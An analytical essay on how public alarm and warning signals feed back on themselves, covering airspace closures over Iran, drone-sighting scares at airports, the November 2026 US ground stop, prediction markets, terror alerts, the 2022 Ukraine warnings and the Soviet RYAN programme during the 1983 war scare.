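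Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at US bases in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. It put its air defences on alert for an American response but left its airspace open. About four hours later, Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from Tehran. A Revolutionary Guards unit mistook it for an incoming threat and fired two missiles, killing all 176 people on board. The FAA had banned American airlines from Iranian airspace more than two hours before the flight left, but the ban didn't apply to Ukrainian airlines. Iran denied responsibility for three days. Its investigators later blamed a misaligned radar and failed communication between the unit and its commanders.

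Closing Tehran's airspace that night would have delayed some flights. Cases like these make the argument for closing early look somewhat stronger than it is, because neither closures that prevent a disaster nor unnecessary ones leave a record. Even so, a shootdown is so much worse than delays that many needless closures would be justified to avoid one. Alarm also contributed to the shootdown of PS752, because the missile crew expected an American attack and mistook the airliner for one.

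### The night of 14 January 2026

Iran closed its airspace sooner in the crisis that led to the 2026 war. On 14 January the United States moved some personnel out of Al Udeid, its air base in Qatar. Germany advised its airlines to stay out of Iranian airspace, and Lufthansa said it would avoid both Iran and Iraq. At about 22:15 GMT Iran closed its airspace to all flights except international ones with official permission.

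IndiGo flight 6E1808, from Tbilisi to Delhi, had crossed Iran shortly before the closure. Air India flight AI101, which had just left Delhi for New York, turned back. It landed in dense fog, and one of its engines sucked in a baggage container as it taxied. Iran withdrew the notice shortly before 03:00 GMT, and Iranian airlines were among the first to return. The attack many people expected that night did not happen.

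On 16 January, after Iran had reopened its airspace, EASA recommended that European airlines avoid it at all altitudes. Its bulletin cited possible American military action, which had put Iran's air defences on alert and made them more likely to misidentify an airliner. The war began on 28 February, and Iran and several of its neighbours closed their airspace after the first strikes.

### What an empty sky means

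StrikeRadar treats a fall in the number of airliners over Iran as a sign of danger, on the grounds that airlines receive security advice the public doesn't see. According to the site, several airlines rerouted hours before Iran's missiles hit Al Asad air base in Iraq in January 2020. Some may have, since airlines were already on guard after Soleimani's death. But the FAA's flight ban and the best-documented rerouting came after Iran had fired. Airliners were still leaving Tehran when PS752 took off, so a flight counter would have shown traffic when the danger was greatest.

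In January 2026 the airspace emptied, but no attack followed. A low flight count can mean that airlines have secret warnings, are following public ones, or have changed their schedules. EASA's bulletin relied on a publicly reported threat. European airlines that followed it would have lowered the count, which StrikeRadar's visitors could have taken as a sign that airlines had secret information.

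The aviation signal compares traffic with a normal level, not with recent days, so it doesn't fade after a week as the oil signal does. An advisory that kept airlines away for a month could raise the score for the whole month. If the aviation signal rose from 20 to 90, it would add about 17 points before any multiplier.

Public threats have emptied airspace, and monitors then count the empty airspace as separate evidence of the threat. A monitor could reduce this double counting by checking whether a fall in traffic follows a published notice, and giving extra weight only to falls that don't. The feedback loop isn't yet complete, because nothing suggests that a regulator or airline has consulted a monitor before changing a route. They have better sources, including their governments' intelligence.

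### Drone sightings

Reports of drones near airports are the best-documented case of alarm producing more reports. Suppose that on an ordinary night 10,000 people look at the lights above an airport, and one in 10,000 mistakes an aircraft for a drone. That produces one false report. After alarming news, 100,000 people might look up, each five times as likely to make that mistake, which would produce 50 false reports even if there were no drones.

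| Place | Reports | What closed | Physical proof of a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatwick, near London, December 2018 | 129, of which police rated 109 credible | The runway, for most of 33 hours, affecting about 1,000 flights | None |
| New Jersey, November–December 2024 | Over 5,000 tips to the FBI, of which about 100 merited follow-up | Stewart airport in New York State, for about an hour; 22 areas of New Jersey to drones, for a month | Lawful drones were flying; none shown to be hostile |
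| Copenhagen, September 2025 | Two or three large drones, according to police | The airport, for nearly four hours, affecting about 20,000 passengers | None published in the following months |

Four days after the first drone report at Gatwick, a senior detective said there might never have been a drone. The police soon called this a miscommunication. Their chief constable then said he was certain there had been one, but that some witnesses might have seen the drones police had launched to look for it. The search may therefore have produced some of the evidence for continuing it. Police arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them £200,000 in damages and costs. They closed the case in September 2019 without finding a culprit, still maintaining that the drone was real.

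In New Jersey the first reports came from around Picatinny Arsenal, an Army research site. On 11 December 2024 Congressman Jeff Van Drew said that the drones came from an Iranian "mothership" off the East Coast. The Pentagon denied it the same day. On 16 December four federal agencies said that people had seen a mix of lawful drones, planes, helicopters and stars, but acknowledged some sightings of drones over military sites. In January 2025 the new administration said that the FAA had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes. Most of the tips that investigators received were of no use to them.

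Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the Copenhagen incident the most serious attack on the country's critical infrastructure so far and would not rule out Russian involvement. Within days, drone sightings had closed Aalborg airport and caused alarm at several military bases. Denmark banned civilian drone flights during a European summit the following week, which made it easier to treat any drone in the air as suspicious. Airports in Germany and Belgium closed that autumn after similar reports. The Dutch newspaper Trouw and the website Dronewatch later examined about 60 incidents in 11 European countries and found no proof of a drone in about 40 of them.

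People had good reason to be nervous. On the night of 9 September, about 20 Russian drones had entered Poland, where NATO fighters shot some down and the authorities closed four airports, including Warsaw's main one. Investigators found the wreckage. In Lithuania, balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes from Belarus repeatedly closed Vilnius airport that October, and police recovered many of them. A lack of wreckage does not prove that a sighting was false, because a small drone that flies home leaves none. The evidence from Gatwick and Copenhagen is too thin to show whether the alarm began with a drone, but witnesses who had been told to look for one cannot be counted as 109 independent sources.

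### The American halt of 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which prevents aircraft from taking off but lets those already in the air continue and land. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says the order came at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern because of a "technical problem". PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) reports that it was the second such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first, in January 2023, followed a fault in the system that sends notices to pilots.

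Hanson (2026) reported in Newsweek's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports had become unstable. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA said the stop did not directly cause all of them. Routers were sending roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than the FAA's ageing equipment could handle. On 30 November L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse when a circuit moved from copper wire to fibre. The router's manufacturer said its device had worked as the installer configured it. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack, but its public account, dated 15 November, still described the root cause as under investigation.

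Some people suspected Iran, and they had some reason to. Four days before the halt, France had accused a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards of sabotaging refrigerators at more than 700 shops in October, according to The Media Line's *FAA Shutdown, European Cyberattacks Expose Infrastructure Risks as Iran Tensions Rise* (2026). On 14 November, Coleman warned newsletter readers in *The Airports Froze for Four Hours* (2026) that a wrong guess about the cause could start a world war. He also repeated odds of Iranian involvement from someone else's summary of a professor's remarks. A talk show was titled *Is America Under Attack?* (Ali, 2026).

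Official doubts about the Iran theory became public within an hour and a half. At 4:53 p.m., Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S.*, relayed a CNN report that, according to two law enforcement officials, preliminary evidence did not point to a cyberattack. CBS News reported in *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* that the White House saw no indication of a "nefarious act".

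Officials did not entirely rule out a cyberattack. Ma (2026), in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have…*, reported that the homeland security secretary said on the Friday night that nothing was certain yet. Two days later the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the intelligence agencies and the FBI had joined a call about the failure and found none of the usual "footprints" of a hack. He added that the FBI might still find something.

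The speculation had no visible effect on policy. The security agencies were already examining the possibility of an attack before the newsletters appeared, because control centres had failed. The accounts by Hanson, Ma and The Media Line describe no military or diplomatic step against Iran in response to the halt. This evidence is limited, since governments don't publish everything they consider. But the people who could have retaliated had their own information, as they did in Hawaii in 2018.

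The halt could not have moved StrikeRadar's aviation signal, which covers only Iran, but coverage of the halt could have moved its news signal. A headline denying an Iranian attack would raise the score just as an accusation would. For example, the hypothetical headline "No evidence of Iranian attack behind US flight halt" would count as a full alert.

### Bulletins and standards of proof

After MH17, ICAO set up a website where states could share warnings about conflict zones, but few did, because intelligence services dislike revealing what they know and governments are reluctant to call a neighbour's airspace dangerous. EASA's bulletins work better because one agency collects the information and publishes a single recommendation. They can still come late, as in January 2026, and airlines may heed a bulletin less if it stays in force for months while others fly the route safely.

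Canada began an international campaign called Safer Skies after the downing of flight PS752, which killed 55 of its citizens. In 2021 the Dutch Safety Board recommended more precaution when a conflict escalates suddenly, so that airlines leave the airspace first and assess the danger afterwards. Airlines would burn more fuel and fly longer routes, and detours crowd the routes that remain open. Travellers trying to leave the danger zone would also lose their flights when they most needed them. More precaution would also make empty skies harder for crisis monitors to interpret, because airspace would empty more often without an attack.

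Under EASA's 2021 guidance, airports should judge how credible each drone report is and consider smaller measures before closing altogether. A stricter rule would require a second kind of evidence, such as a radar track or a camera image, before a long closure. The equipment for this is expensive, and Gatwick had spent about £5 million on it within weeks of its shutdown. Radar can also confuse a drone with a bird, and detectors that pick up a drone's radio link miss one that flies a programmed route without it. Aircraft may also be landing near a real drone while staff look for the second piece of evidence.

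Airports can reasonably demand more proof of a drone than states should of a missile threat. No drone collision is known to have brought down an airliner, whereas Gatwick's closure cost easyJet alone £15 million. An airport could pause landings for ten minutes after a credible report, then reopen unless a sensor or a trained observer confirms the drone. Further calls from people who have seen the news should not extend the pause.

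## Public alarm and government decisions

Moving troops or opening talks is harder to reverse than closing a runway over a phone call, and a head of government can usually consult an intelligence service first. A monitor's public score could still influence such a decision if officials read it, or if it alarms voters, investors and journalists, who then press officials to act. There is little evidence that officials read the scores. There is much more research on pressure on officials, but nearly all of it concerns governments' own warnings.

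### Do officials read the scores?

The American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote in an October 2026 memo on betting that "our enemies watch movements in these markets," according to ABC News' *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet* (2026). The memo forbids troops to bet on nonpublic information, partly because such bets give enemies a signal. The reported passages include no case of an enemy acting on the odds. Robert Ralston, who studies international security at the University of Birmingham, was more tentative, saying in Military Times' *Unregulated prediction market may endanger US national security, experts and lawmakers warn* (2026) that one could imagine an adversary going on alert after bets that seemed to come from Pentagon insiders.

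American officials know about prediction markets. In April the White House warned its staff not to trade on private information, on the same day as a report that new Polymarket accounts had placed well-timed bets on a ceasefire with Iran. But the warning was about staff profiting from government decisions, and isn't evidence that officials use the odds to make those decisions.

The best evidence of official use comes from forecasting sites where nobody bets money. In *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, Ingber interviewed Adam Siegel, whose company writes software for such sites. Siegel said that Ukrainian officials send questions to Glimt, a Swedish site where citizens make forecasts, and that some of Kyiv's open-source analysis uses the answers. Britain's intelligence analysts had a forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, which has closed. Siegel has a commercial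 interest in forecasting sites, and a forecast used in an analysis is still several steps from a decision.

*The Rise of Geopolitical Prediction Markets*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that more than 4,000 American intelligence officers used a prediction market on a classified network in the 2010s, making over 190,000 trades. It also gives a reason why an official might look at public odds. In June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of American strikes on Iran, while the odds of strikes by the end of the week were 58% on prediction markets and the bombers were already on their way. That is one success, but the odds on the same kind of market were only 10% three days before the attack of February 2026.

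Officials who consult the odds have good reason to keep quiet about it. The Pentagon designed the Policy Analysis Market of 2003 for intelligence analysts, but closed it a day after its public unveiling because of the outcry over "betting on death", according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions*. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that officials ignore the odds. Still, no published account describes a government that changed its course on a war because of StrikeRadar, World Monitor or Polymarket.

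### When a government acts on a price

If a government used betting odds to decide when to seek talks, the odds would partly forecast that government's response. Suppose traders know that a foreign ministry will open talks once the price of a strike contract passes 60 cents, and that talks would cut the chance of a strike to 30%. Traders who put the chance of a strike without talks at 90% won't pay 90 cents, because talks would make the contract worth only 30. But if the price falls below 60, the ministry does nothing and the contract is worth 90, so they buy, which keeps the price around 60.

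It would also hover around 60 if the danger without talks were 70%. The ministry can't tell these two situations apart, although they may call for very different efforts.

Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, found a subtler loss that doesn't depend on a threshold. In their model, informed traders have rough private information about the health of a company, such as a bank, and trade its shares. Other trades are random, so the price mixes information with noise. The more heavily the informed traders bet, the more the price reveals. The government then decides how much to help the company, using the price and its own private information.

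This result arises because the traders dislike risk. If the government rescues weak banks on the basis of its own information, the rescue works like insurance for a trader who has overestimated a bank. She therefore bets more on what she knows, and the price becomes more informative. If the government instead takes its information from the price, she loses this insurance, because she can see the price too and has already allowed for any rescue it will prompt. She bets less, and the government learns less from the price.

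Their equation for the price can be rearranged to compare it with the price in a market where the government never intervenes:

Relative informativeness = (1 − xw) ÷ ((1 − xw)² + k × (xw)²)

- x is the share of a bank's shortfall that the government makes up.
- w is the weight that the government gives its own information when it judges the bank's health.
- k is the variance of the error in the government's information, divided by the variance that a trader still faces after seeing the price.

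Suppose x is 0.5 and k is 1. If the government gives its own information a weight of 60%, the price is 21% more informative than it would be without intervention. At a weight of 20% the gain falls to 10%, and at zero it disappears. So a price that a government relies on completely is still informative, but it lacks the extra information it would carry if the government also used its own.

The result also applies to war contracts if talks take the place of the rescue. A trader who has seen bombers moving may buy strike contracts, but she risks having overestimated the danger. A ministry that uses its own intelligence will put less effort into talks when the danger is low, so the contract loses less value if she is wrong.

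Bond and Goldstein conclude that a government should commit in advance to using the price somewhat less than seems sensible once the price is known, and should keep collecting its own information. Being open about its policy goal makes the price more informative, but publishing its own estimate of the bank's health makes the price less informative by reducing the traders' advantage.

These conclusions reverse when the government's action makes matters worse for those already in trouble, as when it shuts weak banks. Traders then bet more heavily if the government relies on the price. The equivalent in a crisis is a government that strikes first when it sees signs of danger. By this logic, its relying more on the odds would make them more informative. Even so, Bond and Goldstein find that a price is harder to learn from in this case than when a government takes moderate corrective action.

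Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford described a related problem for central banks in 1997. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates whenever private forecasters expect inflation above 2%, and the forecasters trust it to keep inflation at 2%. They will always forecast 2%, and they will be right, but the bank will learn nothing from their forecasts about when to raise rates. Similarly, if diplomats always responded perfectly to the odds of war, the odds would stay low, and diplomats could no longer use them to decide when to act.

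Nobody has tested either argument on war contracts, and both matter only if governments act on the odds. They also apply less to a score calculated by a formula, because headlines and flight counts are not predictions of what a ministry will do. Polymarket has only 6% of the weight in StrikeRadar's formula.

### Terror warnings and presidential approval

From 2002 to 2011 the United States government published an escalation score, a colour-coded terror threat level that ran from green to red. Researchers could use it, along with the government's other terror warnings, to measure how official alarm affects a leader's standing.

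Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell University, published the best-known study of government warnings and presidential approval in 2004. He compared 26 warnings reported in the Washington Post between February 2001 and May 2004 with 131 Gallup polls, according to the New York Sun's *Election Desk*. President Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 points in the week after a warning, according to Cornell's announcement, as quoted on the blog Southerly Buster (2004). Willer allowed for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and the capture of Saddam Hussein. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) reports that approval of Bush's handling of the economy also rose, which suggests that warnings improved his general image and not just his reputation on security.

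A change of 2.75 points between two polls could easily be chance, but an average of that size over 26 warnings is much harder to explain that way. The timing of the warnings is a more serious problem, because if officials tended to issue them when the president's approval had slumped, an ordinary recovery would look like the effect of a warning. Willer also didn't measure how long the rise lasted.

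Davis and Silver reached the opposite conclusion using two national surveys and a series of surveys in Michigan between late 2001 and June 2004. Orange alerts, the second-highest level, generally made people more worried about another attack but had no effect on the president's approval. Only a handful of orange alerts were issued in those years, whereas Willer counted many lesser warnings, so the two studies may have measured different things. It remains uncertain whether warnings help a president.

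If warnings do help a government politically, they give it an incentive to exaggerate. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in his 2009 memoir that cabinet colleagues had urged him to raise the threat level just before the 2004 election. He refused. Alarm brings StrikeRadar's maker visitors but not votes. A government that gains votes from alarm and also sets the threat level could produce its own feedback loop, in which each warning makes the next more tempting.

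### The cost of backing down

An alarmed public can push a government towards war only if backing down would hurt the leader politically, because higher approval doesn't force a leader to do anything. In the standard argument, from James Fearon (1994), a leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down looks weak or dishonest to voters, who may punish the leader for it. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost.

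Suppose a disputed island is worth 100 to a government, the losses from a war over it would be 70, and the chance of winning is 50%. Fighting is worth 50 − 70 = −20 and giving way is worth 0, so the government gives way. If it has publicly promised to fight and would lose support worth 30 by breaking the promise, giving way is worth −30, so it fights a war it would rather have avoided.

Audience costs can also prevent wars. A leader who is bluffing is less willing to risk them, so the other side takes a public threat more seriously than a private one and may give way. Fearon thought democracies would send clearer signals for this reason.

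In an experiment published in 2007, Michael Tomz tested whether voters punish empty threats. He gave 1,127 American adults a story in which one country invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out. In another the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both, but 33% disapproved of the president who stayed out and 49% of the one who backed down. The penalty grew when the president had gone further before backing down, for example by deploying troops.

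In a 2011 reply subtitled "A Penny, Not a Pound", Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises and found little sign that audience costs had mattered. Leaders usually prefer vague threats that leave them a way out. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech, and they may want a strong response to an insult whether or not the president has threatened one. For example, President Obama said in 2012 that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line, but most Americans opposed air strikes after a large chemical attack there in 2013. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later showed that people in experiments like Tomz's penalize leaders partly for making a threat at all.

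Tomz's result probably measures accurately how people judge a short hypothetical scenario, and Snyder and Borghard are probably right that the effect shrinks when people have a real war to fear. Either way, the political penalty depends on what the leader has said, so a reading of 90 on StrikeRadar does not commit anyone to act. It could matter if reporters used it to ask a president what he would do, and he answered with a threat he would otherwise have avoided.

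Markets may put more pressure on governments than voters do. When Trump paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025, he cited nervousness in the bond market, and the retreat did him little obvious harm.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In the winter of 2021–22 the American government used public alarm deliberately. Russia had gathered more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine. The United States first warned Moscow in private, sending the head of the CIA there in early November, and then began to publish intelligence it would normally have kept secret for years. On 14 January 2022 officials said that Russia had positioned agents to stage an attack it could blame on Ukraine. On 19 January President Biden said he guessed that Vladimir Putin would "move in". Four days later the State Department ordered the families of embassy staff to leave Kyiv. On 11 February the national security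 adviser, Jake Sullivan, told Americans to leave Ukraine within 48 hours because an invasion could begin at any time.

The Americans hoped to deny Putin surprise and a believable pretext, give allies time to agree on sanctions, and deter an invasion. On 17 February, the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the UN Security Council what he expected Russia to do, hoping that this would prevent it. He said that he would gladly accept criticism if Russia proved him wrong.

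On 28 January President Volodymyr Zelensky objected to talk of imminent war, telling foreign journalists that it was causing panic and damaging Ukraine's economy. The hryvnia, Ukraine's currency, had fallen from about 27.3 to the dollar at the start of the month to almost 29. The central bank raised its interest rate from 9% to 10%, and its foreign reserves fell during January from $30.9 billion to $28.8 billion, partly because of debt payments. In mid-February David Arakhamia, who led Zelensky's party in parliament, said that the "hysteria" was costing the country $2–3 billion a month.

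In August 2022 Zelensky gave a larger figure, telling the Washington Post that if he had spread the warnings himself, Ukraine would have lost $7 billion a month from October onwards. Over five months that would have totaled $35 billion, more than the central bank held. He gave no breakdown and had a reason to defend his decision not to spread them. But a country expecting an invasion resembles a bank with uninsured depositors, because the people who move their money abroad first get the best exchange rate.

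Investors might have left Ukraine even without the American warnings, since they could see the Russian troops in commercial satellite images. The troop buildup prompted both the warnings and the withdrawals, so the $2–3 billion outflow can't all be attributed to the warnings. Ukraine's allies also covered some of the loss. The European Union offered €1.2 billion in emergency aid in late January, and the United States offered a $1 billion loan guarantee in February.

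The warnings did not deter Russia, which invaded Ukraine on 24 February, but they may have helped discredit its pretexts. On 18 February the leaders of the Russian-backed separatists announced an emergency evacuation, claiming that Ukraine was about to attack. Data in the video files showed that the announcements had been recorded two days earlier, and few people outside Russia believed them. Within days of the invasion the allies had frozen roughly half of the Russian central bank's reserves, though they might have agreed to this without the warnings once they saw tanks heading for Kyiv.

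There is also little sign that publicity trapped Putin into a war. Russia had denied any plan to invade, so he could have sent the troops home and mocked the Americans for their false alarm. His foreign ministry's spokeswoman was already mocking the warnings. On 16 February, which some reports had given as the date of the attack, she asked Western media to publish a schedule of Russia's invasions for the year so that she could plan her holidays.

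The pressure fell mostly on the threatened government and pushed Zelensky to reassure people. He kept the economy running until the invasion, and the central bank then fixed the exchange rate and limited cash withdrawals. But many civilians in places that Russia soon occupied or besieged had made no plans to leave. Ukrainians criticised him bitterly for this after the August interview. A warning that frightens investors can therefore lead a government to play down a danger that its citizens need to know about.

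### Warnings that nobody acts on

France and Germany also received the American warnings but doubted them. France's most senior general, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that his intelligence service had thought an invasion too costly for Russia to attempt. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning the invasion began and had to leave overland.

Governments have often failed to act on warnings of war. In January 1994 General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, told UN headquarters in New York that an informant had described arms caches and plans to kill Tutsis. Headquarters refused him permission to seize the weapons, and the genocide began in April.

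In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues call officials' failure to act on warnings the "warning-response gap". They argue that officials wait for more certainty, are occupied with current crises, and have not agreed beforehand which level of risk should trigger which action. Warning systems also tend to raise the alarm when violence is close, which leaves little time for prevention. Monnier and colleagues cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper that estimated a return of $26 to $75 for each dollar spent on prevention in countries that had not yet had a conflict.

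Governments neglect prevention despite its high returns, partly because when a warning succeeds, no war occurs to show that it was right. Other forecasts that prompt their own prevention have the same problem. Low probabilities also discourage governments from acting. If a monitor correctly gives each of ten countries a 10% chance of war, a government that acts on all ten warnings will on average have sent help to nine countries that would have stayed at peace anyway. Ministers can expect criticism for that spending at the next budget.

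People who build and use such systems met in Stockholm and online from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the Data for Peace conference. The Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* reports 150 people attending in person and more than 1,500 registered for the online day. The call for proposals had described early warning as "underused and underfunded" in peacebuilding. Uppsala University's *Agenda, Monday 15 June (Stockholm)* lists a panel on decision-makers' limited trust and the weak links to policy. The participants want more money for early warning, so their complaint isn't neutral, but governments hardly dispute it.

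Some of the mistrust may be reasonable. According to the description of another panel, data sets have predicted mass atrocities with "an impressive 97% accuracy". If atrocities begin in three of every 100 countries in a given year, a forecast of no atrocities anywhere would also be 97% accurate. Officials need to know how many flagged countries went on to have atrocities, and how many atrocities occurred in countries that nobody had flagged.

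Foreign ministries use early-warning systems, mainly ones designed for officials. The conference's second day included a panel on building such systems into institutions' decisions, with speakers from the German, Finnish and British foreign ministries and the EU's diplomatic service. Another session that day, led by the Danish Refugee Council, argued that the problem is no longer just information but also the political, financial and operational commitment to act under uncertainty, according to Uppsala University's *Agenda, Tuesday 16 June (Stockholm)*.

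That session compared conflict with drought and other climate shocks. Aid agencies can arrange money for climate shocks in advance and release it when a forecast passes an agreed trigger, so they don't have to argue for it each time. Similar arrangements for violence are rare. Adopting them would tie action directly to a score, a link that seems to be missing between war dashboards and governments. The risk would depend on the action. Sending grain and tents to a border town on a false alarm would waste some money, but sending troops could frighten the neighbouring country.

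## The Soviet RYAN programme and the war scare of 1983

A government that moves troops on a false alarm may frighten a neighbour that has a warning system of its own. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union ran such a system to detect signs that the United States was about to launch its nuclear missiles without warning. Soviet officials called it RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", and sometimes VRYAN, with a V for "surprise". Like a war dashboard, it combined a list of indicators with a score and a danger level, but its readers commanded thousands of nuclear warheads.

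Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told its officers in May 1981 that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. Soviet leaders had lived through the German surprise attack of June 1941, and a new American missile, the Pershing II, added to their worry. NATO planned to put it in West Germany at the end of 1983, and the Soviets calculated that it would cut the warning time for Moscow to about eight minutes. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report that the US government declassified in 2015, notes that the missile could not reach Moscow. Warsaw Pact officials had overestimated its range by 700 kilometres.

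### What the agents counted

In February 1983 Moscow sent the KGB's London office a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a commentary by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer on files from the Stasi, the East German security service, describes some of them. Officers had to find out where British leaders would shelter and how much blood the blood banks held, and to watch the heads of churches and banks. Later instructions added slaughterhouses and post offices. Officers in the United States had to follow the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because the rich would hide their valuables before a war.

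The catalogue eventually reached 292 indicators in five groups: political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) lists some of them, including unusually full car parks, officials all leaving a ball or dinner abruptly, and museums closing to evacuate their collections. Others were more sensible, such as protective suits for troops and heavier maintenance of nuclear missiles. Nate Jones, who has commented on the Stasi files, thinks the full list makes the programme look more rational than the short version that first became public.

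Even a sensible list of that length will produce alarms by chance. The Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree. If each of those had a one in 20 chance of appearing in a month when no attack was being prepared, about 11 would appear in such a month on average. A full car park at the White House, for example, could be a sign of war, but also of a budget dispute or a party. The "Pentagon pizza" signal that StrikeRadar has since dropped relied on the same reasoning.

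### A score with a danger line

RYAN was also the name of a computer model that the KGB began running in 1979 to compare the overall power of the Soviet Union and the United States, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought these factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the ruling Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

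The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The reported score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB would tell the leadership that it could not guarantee the country's security |

The score measured strength, but the danger of an American attack depended on intentions. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough, so they read a low score as a warning. The calculation could not have shown that a much stronger American president had no wish for war. The score was also relative, so it could fall while Soviet power grew. If American power had grown by 5% a year and Soviet power by 1%, a score of 45 would have dropped below 40 in just over three years.

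The Board's account includes a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. Censors removed the surrounding words, so readers can't tell who made the claim or how that person knew. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any contingency plan on the model, and said it was unclear how far the model influenced the Politburo's thinking. It suspected that the leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers, would have found a number persuasive.

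Miles describes a much less finished system. In East German records, Soviet officials treated RYAN as an unsolved research problem until early 1985. Barely a month before the scare of November 1983, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions had not yet been made. The list of indicators was not finalised until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, later called the programme a "burdensome waste of time". One senior party official in Moscow pointed out that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles, and doubted that Soviet computers would do better.

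Both accounts could be right if they concern different machines. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, described a large computer at the Soviet defence ministry that compared the two sides' strength. The system that Kryuchkov discussed with the Stasi was supposed to process spies' reports. Either way, the reading of 45 comes from sources that the US government has not disclosed.

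### Reports to order

The spies' reports could do harm even without a computer. In 1983 Moscow ordered the London office to report on RYAN every two weeks, even when it had nothing new. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, none of the political officers working on RYAN believed an American attack was near. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They suspected the office was partly responsible for the mistake, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

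The KGB's London office kept sending Moscow reports of possible war preparations. In March 1984 the office's chief ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base in England. The office had read about the exercise in a British newspaper, but sent the report to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". That same month a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC item on cruise missiles. The office also reported a local campaign asking people to give blood, because blood drives were on the list of possible signs of war preparations, and Moscow singled out that report for praise.

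KGB officers usually left out the source of a report, so a reader in Moscow could not tell a newspaper story from a stolen secret. The reports seemed to confirm what headquarters already feared, and headquarters asked for more. The Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", and Gordievsky called it a vicious circle. It could continue even if no one in London believed in the threat, because an officer who sent nothing got a reminder, while one who sent trivia might get a commendation.

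Moscow also enlisted its allies in RYAN. Andropov went to Prague to complain about the Czechoslovak response, and the Czechoslovak interior minister then told his country's leaders that a surprise nuclear attack would come sooner or later. The head of the KGB's RYAN programme later called Czechoslovak reporting on an American emergency agency "priceless". Matching reports from Prague and London would have seemed to corroborate each other, although both were responses to the same request from Moscow.

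Headquarters' fear prompted officers' reports, which in turn fed the fear, but the American plans they were meant to detect never entered this cycle. The cycle also weakened. By the middle of 1984, officers returning from Moscow found that the subject had become a ritual. When London's acting chief raised it with a friend at headquarters in January 1985, the friend replied with "a strong Russian expletive". The attack had not come, and the leaders who feared it most had died or lost their posts. A loop with a gain above 1 would not have faded so easily unless it had first reached its ceiling. The monthly summaries continued until at least April 1989.

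### Able Archer, November 1983

By the autumn of 1983, Soviet-American relations were at their worst in about twenty years. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise used new message formats and simulated moving forces through every stage of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads.

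The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the Soviet response as unparalleled. Soviet commanders in East Germany and Poland put air units on alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to delivery units. The air force stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. According to Gordievsky, Moscow cabled its offices in Western Europe on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases.

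The Board concluded that American actions might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It had little doubt that Soviet officials were worried but found it hard to judge how worried they were, and American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparation for war. Soviet commanders had a particular reason to distrust exercises, because their own forces had used one as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a later study by the CIA historian Fischer, also concluded that the fear "was for real".

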